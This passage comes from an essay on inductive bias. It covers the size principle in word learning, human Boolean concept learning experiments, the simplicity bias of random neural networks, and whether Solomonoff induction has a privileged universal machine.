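Experiments disagree about narrowing, but most find that adults who learn a new word from one dalmatian extend it to other dogs much more readily than to other animals. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues studied this intermediate level in 1976 and called it basic. Members of a basic-level category, such as dogs, are fairly similar to each other and fairly different from everything else. According to Xu and Tenenbaum, Rosch's group found that adults almost always use basic-level names when they name objects spontaneously, a stronger preference than they show in tests of perception or movement.

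Xu and Tenenbaum's model partly separates two possible reasons for favouring the basic level, which are that things in the world cluster that way and that people talk that way. Its ordinary prior favours groups that stand out. In the tree made from the adults' ratings, the group of all dogs gets nearly six times the prior of the group just below it, roughly the dogs with a lot of white on them. This advantage of about 2.5 bits comes from how similar the objects look to people. But the groups that stand out most are animals, vegetables and vehicles, so distinctiveness alone does not single out the basic level. Matching the adults also required the extra factor of ten, which adds another 3.3 bits.

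Xu and Tenenbaum interpret that factor as knowledge about how people use words, since speakers use basic-level names far more often than subordinate ones, even though more subordinate names exist. The factor did not improve the fit for children, who extended a word from one object to only 40% of the basic-level matches. Xu and Tenenbaum suspect that the preference for the basic level develops with experience of language, which would make it a prior that learners acquire from earlier words. However, Lewis and Frank describe young children as sharing the adults' bias, and Xu and Tenenbaum call for tests with more categories.

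### Numbers and materials

Word learning is an imprecise test of the size principle, because nobody knows exactly how many dogs a learner has in mind. Tenenbaum's number game, described in his 1999 doctoral thesis, avoids this problem. A computer program has a hidden rule that picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It shows people a few numbers that fit the rule, and they judge which others fit.

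Given only 16, people spread their guesses over several kinds of number, such as even numbers, powers of two and numbers close to 16. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they settle on powers of two. The size principle can explain this change, but elimination cannot, because all four numbers are also even. The range contains 50 even numbers and six powers of two (counting from 2), so one example favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and four favour them by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. Given four numbers that are merely close together, such as 16, 23, 19 and 20, people generalise to other nearby numbers.

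The game also shows that the size principle can't explain people's generalisations without a prior. "Powers of two except 32" fits the same four numbers and has only five members, so the size principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. It favours the rule that contains just the four examples over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. People hardly consider either rule. In terms of code lengths, their names for these rules must be at least 1.1 and 2.3 bits longer, respectively, than their name for "powers of two".

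A concept's size can also decide between concepts that overlap without either containing the other. Xu and Tenenbaum discuss an experiment by Prasada, Ferenz and Haskell (2002) in which people saw an irregularly shaped lump of an unfamiliar material and preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several lumps with the same irregular shape, they preferred "a blicket", as if it named a kind of object. Xu and Tenenbaum explain the switch by assuming that English speakers distinguish more shapes than materials, so a category defined by one shape is smaller than one defined by one material. Several lumps of the same odd shape would then be a bigger coincidence if "blicket" named the material. They offered this explanation after the fact, and it depends on how finely a language divides shapes and materials, which they note varies between languages.

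## Which description languages do people and neural networks favour?

Judgments in the number game put a lower limit on the length of people's description of "powers of two except 32". Psychologists have used similar reasoning to study the description language itself. If people find a rule easier the shorter it is in their own terms, then ranking rules by how easy people find them gives evidence about those terms. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) treats the grue problem as an experimental tool of this kind as well as a philosophical puzzle.

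### Six types of category

Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins ran the classic experiment in 1961. Their objects had three yes-or-no features, like the beads, and each concept included four of the eight possible kinds of object. There are 70 such concepts, but many become identical if we swap features or swap "yes" and "no" for a feature. Treating those as the same leaves six types. In the table, the length of a formula is the total number of times features appear in it.

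| Type | Example with beads | Difficulty for people | Length according to Feldman | Shortest with "and", "or", "not" | Shortest with "exclusive or" as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | easiest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | red or spotted, but not both | second | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | small and red, or large and spotted | tied third | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | at least two of red, spotted and large | tied third | 6 | 5 | 5 |
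| V | red, or spotted and large, but not all three | tied third | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | an odd number of the three features | hardest | 10 | 10 | 3 |

"Red" is an example of the easiest type and "odd number" of the hardest. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman proposed that the longer a concept's shortest formula is, the harder the concept is to learn. Ranking the six types by his formula lengths gives the same order as ranking them by how hard people find them.

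Feldman tested this on 41 types of concept, with three or four features and two to four members. The 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas, sorted into examples and non-examples, for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified each amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. Length explained between 37% and 98% of the variance in accuracy, depending on the group of concepts. Over all the concepts, length and one other factor together explained about half the variance. The participants had seen every amoeba with its label, so the experiment measured how well they could retain a rule, and only indirectly how they would extend one to new cases. Even so, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* (2003) argues that such a strong effect of complexity counts against theories that people merely store examples.

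People also did better when the smaller group was labelled "example". Formula length can't explain this, because a concept and its complement have equally long formulas. Feldman used this effect to reinterpret an old finding that people learn "and" more easily than "or". Of the four combinations of colour and pattern, "red and spotted" includes one and "white or plain" includes the other three, so the two are the same type of concept with the labels exchanged.

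Some of Feldman's lengths are not the shortest possible. He used heuristics because finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable. The table's example of type III has only four mentions, and "red and (spotted or large), or spotted and large" expresses type IV in five. With these corrections, type III is as short as type II, although people find it harder, and types III, IV and V no longer tie. *A note on the complexity of Boolean concepts* also disputes Feldman's account of the six types.

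The last column raises a more basic problem for Feldman's conclusion that difficulty reflects "intrinsic mathematical complexity" and not an idiosyncratic human bias. If "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both) is a basic connective, "odd number" takes three mentions, fewer than "at least two of the three". "And", "or" and "not" can express everything the larger set can, so expressive power is no reason to prefer either set. People's difficulty with type VI is better read as evidence that "exclusive or" is not a simple connective for them.

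### Rules with a prior

Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues turned this idea into a Bayesian model in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (2008). A small grammar generates definitions by joining features with "and", then joining those groups with "or". Each step in building a definition has some probability, and the model averages over all possible values of those probabilities. Longer definitions take more steps, so they have lower priors. With four features, a definition that mentions one feature is tens of thousands of times as probable as one that mentions all four. Reusing a feature lowers the prior less than adding a new one. The model also allows a small probability that any example is an outlier, so an example that doesn't fit a simple rule doesn't necessarily rule it out.

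At one setting of the outlier parameter, the model predicted error rates of 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48% for types I to VI, in line with the human order. This includes the difference between types II and III, which length alone could not explain. A likely reason is that types III, IV and V each have a one-feature rule that is right about six of the eight kinds, so a learner that settles for that rule is wrong 25% of the time. No one-feature rule does better than chance on type II, so a learner is less likely to settle for one instead of finding the full rule.

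The experiments on the six types give learners all or nearly all of the labels, but Goodman and colleagues also ran one with little data. They showed 47 students amoebas with seven yes-or-no features, which makes 128 kinds. For each new species, the students saw three to six examples and two non-examples, chosen at random, for 15 to 30 seconds. They then classified all 128 kinds without feedback. Guessing all 128 answers would give a log loss of 128 bits. The model averaged about 78 bits with the same settings for everyone, and about 63 with two parameters fitted to each set of answers. The model beat guessing on 85% of the 140 sets of answers.

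Most of the students seem to have used rules with only one or two features. One student saw three examples and two non-examples, and 97% of that student's answers agreed with a single-feature rule that fitted four of the five objects, even though another single-feature rule fitted all five. The two rules are the same length, so a preference for short rules can't explain this choice. The model accounts for it by treating each person as if they drew a rule at random according to its probability.

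The model's predictions also depend on the features it starts with, and experiments can test those too. Goodman and colleagues cite a study by John Kruschke in which people learned to categorise objects that varied along two continuous dimensions. They learned a category more easily when its boundary depended on one dimension than when the same boundary was turned by 45 degrees. If the model's dimensions are also turned by 45 degrees, the harder category becomes the simpler one. The result is evidence about which dimensions people start from, just as the six types are evidence about which connectives they use.

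### Which connectives and quantifiers?

Goodman and colleagues chose their grammar for ease of exposition and did not endorse it as the correct one. Piantadosi and colleagues set out to compare grammars. One of their candidates has a single connective, NAND, which means "not both". NAND can express anything that "and", "or" and "not" can, but it changes which concepts are short:

| Concept | Connectives needed with "and", "or", "not" | Connectives needed with NAND alone |
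|---|---|---|
| not both red and spotted | 2 | 1 |
| red and spotted | 1 | 3 |
| red or spotted | 1 | 3 |

A learner who thought in NAND would find "not both" easier than "both", but people did better on the concept "circle and blue" than on "not both circle and blue". Piantadosi and colleagues warn against relying on raw accuracy, though, because concepts differ in how well guessing works and in how informative their examples are. A learner can also score well by learning a closely related concept.

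They therefore modelled the whole course of learning. They taught 108 concepts to 1,596 people recruited online, most of whom were given only a few. Participants had to work out which objects the invented word "wudsy" applied to. Each saw 25 sets of one to five shapes, classified every shape in a set, and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. Some concepts depended only on the object itself, such as "circle or blue", while others depended on the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a blue object". The sets were random, so that participants would not think a teacher had chosen them. Overall accuracy was 78%, compared with 56% for guessing.

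For each grammar, the researchers fitted a Bayesian learner's parameters, including how quickly it forgot examples, to people's answers on one sequence of sets for each concept. They then tested its predictions on a second sequence. A grammar with many extra connectives could fit the first sequence better just by having more parameters, but this would not help it predict the second.

The best-fitting language had a rich set of connectives, including some definable from others, and allowed first-order but not second-order quantification. First-order quantification covers objects, as in "there is another object of the same colour". Second-order quantification covers properties, as in "there is some feature that it shares with every object". Charles Kemp had similarly found, in an experiment modelled on the six types, that people quantify over objects more readily than over features (*Quantification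 and the language of thought*, 2009).

The choice of language can also stop a learner from finding a rule that it can express. In one simulation, the correct concept was "exactly one other object is the same colour". The learner's language had "some" and "every" but not "exactly one", so the rule needed two quantifiers. After all 25 sets, the learner still preferred the simpler rule "there is another object of the same colour". A built-in "exactly one" would have made the correct rule shorter. This concept was also among the third that people learned worst.

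These comparisons identify only the best of the languages tested, on concepts that the researchers picked by hand. The participants were adults, and Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the primitives may have been learned in childhood. They doubt that participants simply thought in English, because people learning "the unique tallest" and people learning "one of the tallest" both wrote "tallest". Kevin Ellis nevertheless predicted human judgments well in 2023 without settling on one formal language, using a model whose hypotheses are written in English. A language model generates the hypotheses, and a Bayesian calculation weights them using a prior fitted to human data.

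### Simplicity or ease of processing?

The psychologist Ansgar Endress objected in 2013 that ease of processing explains such results better than formal simplicity does. He was criticising a Bayesian model of how people learn patterns in strings of syllables, such as the last syllable repeating the one before it. The model used the size principle, which favours the more specific of two rules. Endress reported experiments in which people preferred the more salient rule, even when it was not the more specific one. He also argued that such models are flexible enough to fit almost any data.

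The objection about flexibility is weaker against Piantadosi and colleagues, because they tested each grammar on answers it had not been fitted to. But other findings support Endress's main point. People do better when the smaller group carries the label, although the formulas have the same length. They also find "blue or green" easier than "circle or blue", which has the same form but requires attention to both shape and colour.

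The clearest case comes from the six types themselves, where type II becomes harder than types III, IV and V when people can't easily attend to one dimension of the objects at a time. Rhesus monkeys show the same order. The formulas haven't changed, so their length alone cannot explain the new order. Goodman and colleagues' model also produces this reversal if it tolerates outliers more readily, but they were unsure whether this was illuminating or accidental.

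A defender of description languages can reply that people use a different language for those objects, because a feature nobody can isolate should not count as a primitive. That seems reasonable, but it makes the theory somewhat less predictive, because if the language varies with the display, researchers must work it out again for each kind of object. Much of the explanation then comes from attention and perception.

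### Can anyone learn a concept they can already express?

All these models assume that the learner can state every rule it might learn. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought this showed that nobody really learns concepts. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct several versions of his argument. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them against data.
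2. To test the hypothesis that "dax" means "small or red", a learner must already be able to represent "small or red".
3. Data can change how strongly the learner believes each hypothesis, but not which hypotheses it can represent.
4. So the learner already had the concept and has only acquired a belief about it.

Fodor at first allowed that people could learn concepts composed of simpler ones. But he also held that most concepts expressed by a single word have no parts, and concluded that nearly all of them are innate, notoriously including "carburetor".

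Rule and Piantadosi make three replies. First, they accept that learning may add nothing to what a mind could express in principle, just as writing a Python program doesn't enable Python to compute anything new. But people have limited memory and time, so combining simpler concepts can greatly change what they can express in practice. Second, they deny that most concepts are atoms, arguing that any concept must have a description that gives it internal computational structure. Third, they reject the assumption that a person either has a concept or lacks it, and propose measuring possession in terms of information.

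The third reply helps with a learner that has a universal machine, which can express every computable concept from the start. Fodor's argument applies equally whether a concept's shortest program has 10 bits or 1,000. But ten examples, each providing one bit of evidence, could bring the 10-bit concept to about even odds, while the 1,000-bit concept would remain extremely improbable. When data is scarce, the length of a concept's program matters much more than whether the learner can express it.

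### The bias of random networks

Rule and Piantadosi point out that an artificial neural network is in a similar position. Its structure fixes which functions it can compute, and training only adjusts the weights to choose among them. The mapping from weights to functions is therefore the counterpart of a description language. One can measure the resulting prior by setting the weights at random many times and counting how often each function appears.

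Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that both neural networks and real-world data are biased towards low complexity. They reported that even language models with random weights tend to generate simple sequences. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues measured this bias for concepts with yes-or-no features. As Sterkenburg describes it, they sampled the weights of fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2 to the power of minus its complexity, and different ways of sampling the weights gave much the same prior.

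Their measure of complexity came from Lempel-Ziv file compression, which saves space by referring back to earlier stretches of a string that recur. One version cuts a string into successive pieces, each the shortest that has not appeared before. For example, seven yes-or-no features define 128 kinds of object, and a concept can be written as a string that labels each kind 1 if the concept applies and 0 if it doesn't, in the usual binary order. If redness is the first feature, "red" is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which the method cuts into three pieces. It cuts "has an odd number of the seven features" into 13. If the networks' prior follows this measure, random weights will produce "red" far more often than "odd number", in line with people's sense that "red" is a much more natural concept.

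But "odd number" can have a short program on a machine that counts features, and Lempel-Ziv compression cannot count them. This matters because Mingard and colleagues treat their Lempel-Ziv measure as a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity. They also see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction, because both approaches keep all hypotheses and give exponentially more weight to simpler ones.

Sterkenburg accepts that the measured bias is interesting and possibly significant, but he thinks calling it a proxy for a universal simplicity prior is not very useful and may not even be meaningful. Every computable method of prediction corresponds to some measure of description length, so every such method is biased towards whatever is simple by its own measure. On his view, finding that a network's prior resembles a particular compression method can only be "a starting point", and the next step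 is to ask which kinds of data the bias is appropriate for.

Mingard and colleagues got similar results with other measures of complexity, so their finding doesn't depend on Lempel-Ziv compression in particular. This makes the bias more robust, much as the agreement between small Turing machines and cellular automata did for very short strings. But it is still one particular bias, and Mingard and colleagues weakened it by moving some networks into a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences in the input grow from layer to layer.

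The bias also depends on the network's input features. If the inputs are the alternative bead features from the first section, the list of labels for "odd number" can be four zeros followed by four ones, and the list for "red" is less regular. A network with the same preference for regular lists would then favour "odd number" over "red".

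## Is there a privileged universal machine?

A universal machine's instructions bias a learner much as a network's input features do. Neth therefore asks for a principled reason to prefer a "natural" machine to a gruesome one. Without such a reason, he argues, Solomonoff's method gives us no grounds to expect another zero after a run of zeros. Some writers have tried to supply one by singling out a machine or a small family of machines. Others think the search is a mistake, either because learners with different knowledge ought to use different machines or because nothing important should depend on the choice.

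### Short translations

Hutter has proposed restricting the choice to natural machines, though which machines count as natural remains a matter of judgement. He assumes that any natural machine can run another's programs using only a short interpreter, in which case all natural machines would assign nearly the same complexity to any given string. The main evidence for this assumption is that familiar programming languages have fairly short interpreters for one another.

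In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) quote Leonid Levin on why it is difficult to single out one natural measure of complexity. Levin proposed a measure and expected it to differ from other natural ones by at most a few hundred bits, perhaps by only several tens. But he pointed out that complexity often appears as an exponent, where even tens of bits matter. Ideally the difference would be only a few bits, but that would take "a very explicit idea of the concept of 'naturalness'", which he thought hard to achieve. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody has since used his measure in practice or theory.

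Short translations alone do not define naturalness, because gruesome machines can have them too. Suppose we flip every bit that each natural machine prints after the tenth. The old program for "all zeros" now prints ten zeros followed by ones, and the old program for "ten zeros, then ones" now prints zeros forever. On the machine U from the earlier example, the shortest programs for the two patterns were 10 and 25 bits long, and the flip swaps these lengths. Yet any interpreter that let one of the original machines run another's programs still works for the altered pair, since both now flip the same bits. The altered machines therefore form a family with exactly the same short translations as the originals. The rule for flipping bits is also short, so translations between the two families can be short too.

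### Machines that imitate one another

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, looked for something that distinguishes natural machines from contrived ones. His contrived machine is built much like V, the gruesome machine from the earlier example, except that its one-bit program prints a particular string of a million random bits. This raises the string's probability from about 2^−1,000,000 to more than a half. The contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Müller's idea was that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, so a machine should get more weight the more easily others imitate it. His procedure for finding the weights is as follows:

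1. Start with any universal machine and toss a coin to choose its first input bit.
2. Work out how the machine will treat the rest of its input now that it has read that bit. Some machine treats its whole input in this way, so move to that machine. (V becomes U after reading a 1.)
3. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, choose that bit.
4. Repeat from the new machine, and record the fraction of the time spent at each machine in the long run.

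This process is a Markov chain, which means that each move depends only on the current position. If the fractions settled down, they would give each machine X a weight μ(X), with

μ(X) = Σ μ(Y) P(Y → X)

where P(Y → X) is the chance of moving from Y to X and the sum runs over all universal machines Y. A learner could then use these weights to average the priors of all the machines.

A chain with only U and V illustrates what Müller hoped for. Suppose it moves from V to U with probability 1/2, because one bit is enough, and from U to V with probability 2^−24. In the long run, it is at U about 8 million times as often as at V. Weighting the shortest programs on the two machines by these frequencies gives odds of about 10,900 to 1 for "all zeros" over the grue-like pattern, although V alone gives odds of 1,024 to 1 for the grue-like pattern.

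When the chain includes all universal machines, however, it yields no usable weights. Müller proved this by constructing a sequence of universal machines, M1, M2, …, in which Mi reads i bits. If they are all zeros, Mi becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes the next machine in the sequence. The chance of leaving the sequence is therefore 1/2 at M1, 1/4 at M2 and 1/8 at M3. A walk that starts at M1 has a chance of 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.289, of never leaving, so the long-run probability of being at any given machine is zero.

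A smaller set of machines can have proper weights. In one of Müller's examples, someone picks a reset word and a favourite universal machine, and includes only machines that switch to the favourite whenever the reset word appears in the input. If the word is four bits long, the favourite gets at least 1/16 of the total weight. But other words and favourites give other weights, so the weights still depend on an arbitrary choice.

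Müller gives a more general reason for the failure, which also covers the bit-flipping machines. Strings stand for things only by convention. A description of a box of gas can list the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and changing the convention rearranges the strings. If we apply the same rearrangement to the output of every machine, each machine still imitates the others exactly as before. A procedure based only on which machines imitate which therefore can't favour one convention over another. In the full set of universal machines, every string would need the same probability as infinitely many others, so that probability would have to be zero. If a smaller set of machines does have weights, the set produced by rearranging their outputs has equally good ones.

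Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. But his theorems cover only procedures based on imitation, so an argument based on something else, such as physics or common sense, might still single out a machine.

### The universe as the machine

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical machine that emits it. He makes a machine's prior probability proportional to e^(−λv), where v is its volume and λ sets how fast the probability falls as volume grows. He argues that because every bit takes up space, physical law determines how large a machine must be, so nobody has to choose a reference machine. He adds that a physical measure always corresponds well to a physical source's actual complexity, whereas an artificial language may describe the source badly, which would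 cause extra errors when data are scarce.

For the emeralds, this might well favour "green", since a lamp that always flashes at one frequency could plausibly be smaller than one that counts ten flashes and then changes. But someone must first decide which frequency stands for which bit, and a convention that swapped the two after the tenth flash would reverse the result. Özkural acknowledges that his definition needs an account of what it means to emit a message.

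The value of λ also matters greatly. Özkural considers 1 the unbiased value, though he allows that a smaller one may be preferable. He favours Planck units, in which the unit of volume is about 4 × 10^−105 cubic metres, so a cubic nanometre contains more than 10^77 units. With λ = 1, a machine one cubic nanometre larger than its rival is therefore less probable by a factor of more than e^(10^77), which no learner's data could offset. With a small enough λ, size hardly matters. He also lists six alternatives to volume, based on the energy or action (energy multiplied by time) needed to run a machine, build it or do both, so using a physical measure still requires choosing which one.

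Another drawback Özkural mentions is that the universe is the lowest-level computer there is, and scientists have not yet fully described how it computes. For problems on an everyday scale, which would otherwise be infeasible, he would add prior knowledge about the subject. A learner trying to learn "dog" from three examples would then depend mostly on that added knowledge.

### The simplest language

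In *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor*, Leuenberger (2025) relies on common sense to choose a machine. He proposes the untyped lambda calculus, the notation on which Tromp based his binary language, because its only computational step amounts to cutting and pasting, which a child could quickly learn. A modern microprocessor, with billions of logic gates, would be far too complex.

He replies to two charges of circularity. The first is that we can't pick the simplest language before we have a measure of simplicity. He answers that "simple" had a meaning before anyone formalised it, and that any formal definition has to match what common sense is certain about. The second is that preferring a simple reference language already assumes Occam's razor, the principle he wants to prove. He answers that the preference is justified separately, because a language with large libraries can express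 a complicated model in a few words, so program length in that language would be an unreliable measure of the model's true complexity.

The first answer is reasonable for people who share a common sense, though it makes the choice depend on human judgement, much as Quine's answer to the grue puzzle did. The second seems weaker because it assumes a true complexity that the libraries hide, when the reference language was supposed to define that complexity. A speaker of the grue language could equally object that our word "green" is a library routine that hides a two-branch definition.

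Leuenberger also considers whether many complex languages could compensate for one another's flaws, and dismisses the idea by quoting Müller's conclusion that nobody can get completely rid of machine-dependence. But Müller's argument about conventions also applies to lambda calculus, because someone has to decide what a language's outputs stand for, however simple the language is.

People also measure the simplicity of machines in different ways, such as by counting states and symbols. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) gives the record as two states and three symbols, for a machine Alex Smith found in 2007. It points out that the known small universal machines are so small only because they need an extremely complicated input format. Choosing the machine with the fewest states would therefore move the complexity into the programs. *Simplicity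 via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines* (2009) introduces three more criteria, based on how much information about a machine is available to a formal system of mathematics.

Pure lambda calculus has a technical problem too. It has no bits, so a string has to be encoded as a function, and *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* points out that any such encoding makes the string slightly longer. The difference from an ordinary universal machine therefore grows with the length of the string, as it did for the machine that needed every bit doubled. Leuenberger avoids this problem by using Tromp's version, which adds binary input and output. *Lambda Calculus Prior*, a forum post, constructs a prior from lambda calculus to argue that such a prior is weaker than one based on Turing machines.

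He is mainly concerned with theories of physics, and for complicated models he ignores the translation constant because he considers it relatively small. This reasoning is less helpful for a concept as short as "red".

### A person as the machine

Solomonoff's theory allows any universal machine, and in principle this could be a human brain. The machine would be a person in an empty room with an endless notebook. The input is a string of English instructions, and the output is whatever the person writes down, in a code for sights and sounds. The arrangement is universal if the person can also carry out any computer program by hand when told to. On this machine, "the woman at the end of the street is a witch" is a short program, 360 bits at eight bits per character, because the person already knows what women, streets and witches are. In lambda calculus, a program would have to build those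 concepts out of functions.

A short program need not be a good hypothesis. The witch hypothesis doesn't specify what the woman did or what anyone saw, so its program needs further instructions to reproduce the observations. A hypothesis that allows almost anything gives little probability to what actually happened. For a long video of a walk through a building, an ordinary description of the building would soon do better. With a single strange event to explain, though, the witch hypothesis could keep its initial advantage.

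Leuenberger's reasoning would exclude the brain because it contains too many libraries. The brain also resembles Müller's contrived machine, since a person can run any program after one brief instruction, but a computer would have to simulate the whole brain to imitate the person. Another objection is that a brain reflects years of evidence, so it is more like a posterior than a prior. If the person has already learned from the observations that the learner now wants to explain, those observations are counted twice.

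But this last objection applies only to evidence that the learner will use again. When the learner meets a new word, the brain's earlier learning helps. "Dog" takes 24 bits on this machine, and presumably vastly more in lambda calculus. Replacing the brain with a minimal machine would remove the witch's head start, but also most of what lets a person learn a new word's meaning from three examples.

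### A machine that carries knowledge

Solomonoff came to think that the machine should contain knowledge. According to Özkural, he found an objective universal device but rejected it because it held no prior information. He considered subjectivity a desirable and necessary feature of the theory. On this view, learners with different experience should use different machines, just as they should have different priors. There is then no reason to look for one machine for everyone.

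Özkural agrees that difficult problems require prior knowledge, but he would keep it separate from the machine. A machine U1 that contains a lot of knowledge could consist of a bare machine U and a memory bank M:

P_U1(x) = P_U(x | M)

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a similar division. It suggests that everyone could agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it. Each learner also has a personal store of information, which the machine can read while it runs a program. The store can include interpreters for the learner's preferred languages. If several machines are common knowledge, a short pointer can select one of them. The paper argues that the choice of the common machine then matters little.

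Separating the two makes it easier to see what each learner assumes, but leaves just as many priors to choose from. The paper notes that for any finite store, some other universal machine has the same information built in and behaves exactly like the common machine with that store. We could therefore describe the learner that used V as using U with "ten zeros, then ones" in its store. To call this a prejudice rather than knowledge, we would have to ask what earlier data supported it and how the learner drew conclusions from those data.

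### Claims that hold on every machine

A stricter response is to accept only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the theorems of algorithmic information theory already meet this standard, and it counts as predictions of its own theory only those that do not depend on the machine. For example, after n ones in a row, the probability of another one approaches certainty as n grows, on every universal machine.

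The rule avoids an arbitrary choice, but it gives a learner who has seen ten emeralds no prediction about the next one, because the answer differs between U and V. It also excludes the claim that "red" is simpler than "odd number." Bauwens and colleagues observe that on some universal machines every string has even complexity, and on others every string has odd complexity. In their view, "x is simpler than y" would have an objective, though somewhat arbitrary, meaning if everyone agreed on one programming language. Mathematicians who study long strings don't need this agreement, because their theorems mostly ignore constants, but a child who has heard "dog" three times still has to guess which animals the word covers.

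### Weak constraints instead of short ones

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) proposes replacing simplicity with a different criterion. He argues that a description has a length only relative to an abstraction layer, such as a computer or an organism's body, which supplies a vocabulary. In his model, a fact is the set of states of the world in which it holds, and a statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true at once. A statement's length is the number of facts it contains. If the vocabulary contains every possible fact, every statement is equivalent to a single fact and so can be expressed with length one. For the beads, a vocabulary with one word for each set of kinds would make "red", "odd number" and any arbitrary set of kinds equally short.

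Bennett instead proposes choosing the weakest constraint that fits the examples. A statement's weakness is the number of its completions, which are the statements in the same vocabulary that include it. Suppose the vocabulary is red, white, spotted, plain, large and small. "Red" has nine completions, counting itself, because the pattern can be spotted, plain or unstated and the size can be large, small or unstated. "Red and small" has three, and "red, plain and small" has one. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, describes simplicity as a property of syntax and weakness as a property of function.

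He also explains why short rules often work even though, in his view, shortness is not the cause. A finite vocabulary can't have a word for everything. If weak constraints have short descriptions in it, as they do in this one, choosing short rules will usually mean choosing weak ones. He thinks vocabularies tend to be like this because abstraction layers form around particular goals.

Bennett cites experiments in which weak rules generalised better than simple ones, but he reports the size of the effect differently in two papers. In the earlier paper, he writes that weak rules generalised at 110–500% of the rate of simple rules, or 1.1 to 5 times that rate. In the later one, he describes an improvement of 110–500%, which would mean 2.1 to 6 times the rate.

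In any case, weakness also depends on the vocabulary. The table applies the criterion to the three labelled beads from the start, where the white, plain, small bead was out and the red, plain, small bead and the red, spotted, large bead were in:

| Vocabulary | Weakest constraint that fits | Is the red, spotted, small bead in? |
|---|---|---|
| colour, pattern and size | "red" | yes |
| the three alternative features | "odd number" | no |
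| a word for every set of kinds | "anything except white, plain and small" | yes |

In the last row, the learner puts every unlabelled kind in the concept, whatever it looks like. "Red" and "odd number" are equally weak there, because each is true of four kinds. Bennett could reply that a learner's body and surroundings fix its vocabulary, so nobody can choose another row. That is a fair reply, but it makes the learner's categories depend on its body, much as Quine made them depend on an evolved nervous system.

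Bennett's proof that weakness is the best criterion assumes that all tasks are equally likely. He defends this by arguing that nothing in the environment makes one goal more valuable than another. The even prior over bead concepts also seemed impartial, but it amounted to a strong assumption about the world. The criterion also seems to fit word learning poorly. Applied directly to three dalmatians called "fep", it would favour "animal" over "dalmatian", while the size principle favours "dalmatian". In Bennett's setting, the examples also show which outputs are incorrect, which limits how far a learner will generalise, but a child who hears only positive examples lacks this information.

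### Arguing for a machine

Rathmanner and Hutter treat Solomonoff's method as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate. Such a standard should help us decide which of two methods is better. But after ten green emeralds, if the machine is U it favours a method that predicts green, and if the machine is V it favours one that predicts blue. The prior has bounded regret against every computable method whichever machine we use, so the bound gives no reason to prefer U or V.

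Sterkenburg doubts that linking the prior to Occam's razor achieves much. The link is presumably meant to justify a simplicity bias in learning algorithms, or to explain why algorithms with that bias work well. But choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing weights for hypotheses, so an argument for a machine is an argument for an inductive bias and needs the same kind of support.

For the beads, such support might be that the person labelling them speaks English and probably has a word for the rule. That is a good reason to favour "red", and it is equally good whether the learner specifies its prior by choosing a machine or by listing probabilities.

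## Can earlier learning supply the description language?

A learner finds out from earlier data that English speakers have a word for "red". If earlier data usually supplied reasons like this for choosing a description language, a learner could start with a poor choice of machine and use experience to correct it before learning the next concept.

### Putting old knowledge in front of new data

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the choice of machine can decide what a learner predicts after a short string x, but they point out that the learner has seen other things before x. If y is everything it already knows, it can put y in front of x and predict how the combined string yx continues. Or it can let the machine read y while running programs, which replaces the complexity K(ν) of each hypothesis ν with K(ν|y), the length of the shortest program for ν when y is given as input. They consider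 the two methods nearly equivalent. In the extreme case, y contains all of science, so yx is very long even if x is short, and they conclude that the choice of machine should hardly affect the prediction.

This works when y is relevant to x. In one example, a sequence repeats an image that takes about a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound on the learner's errors is proportional to that length. Once the learner has seen one copy, an instruction to repeat the image is enough to describe the rest of the sequence, so the learner can expect very few further errors.

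A long y does not help if it is about something else. Suppose that y is a library of astronomy and x is the three labelled beads. For two bead concepts,

odds after y = odds before y × P(y | "red") / P(y | "odd number")

The rule someone uses to sort beads doesn't affect the planets, so the fraction is 1. If the machine favoured "odd number" by 25 bits before the learner read the library, it still does afterwards, and a library ten times as long would make no difference.

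A library that defined both concepts would help somewhat. If the library is a billion bits long, a program can point to any passage in it by giving the first and last positions, which take about 30 bits each. Describing a concept the library defines therefore takes at most about 60 bits, plus a fixed instruction for using the passage, even on a machine that would otherwise need thousands. But three examples can't overcome a difference close to 60 bits.

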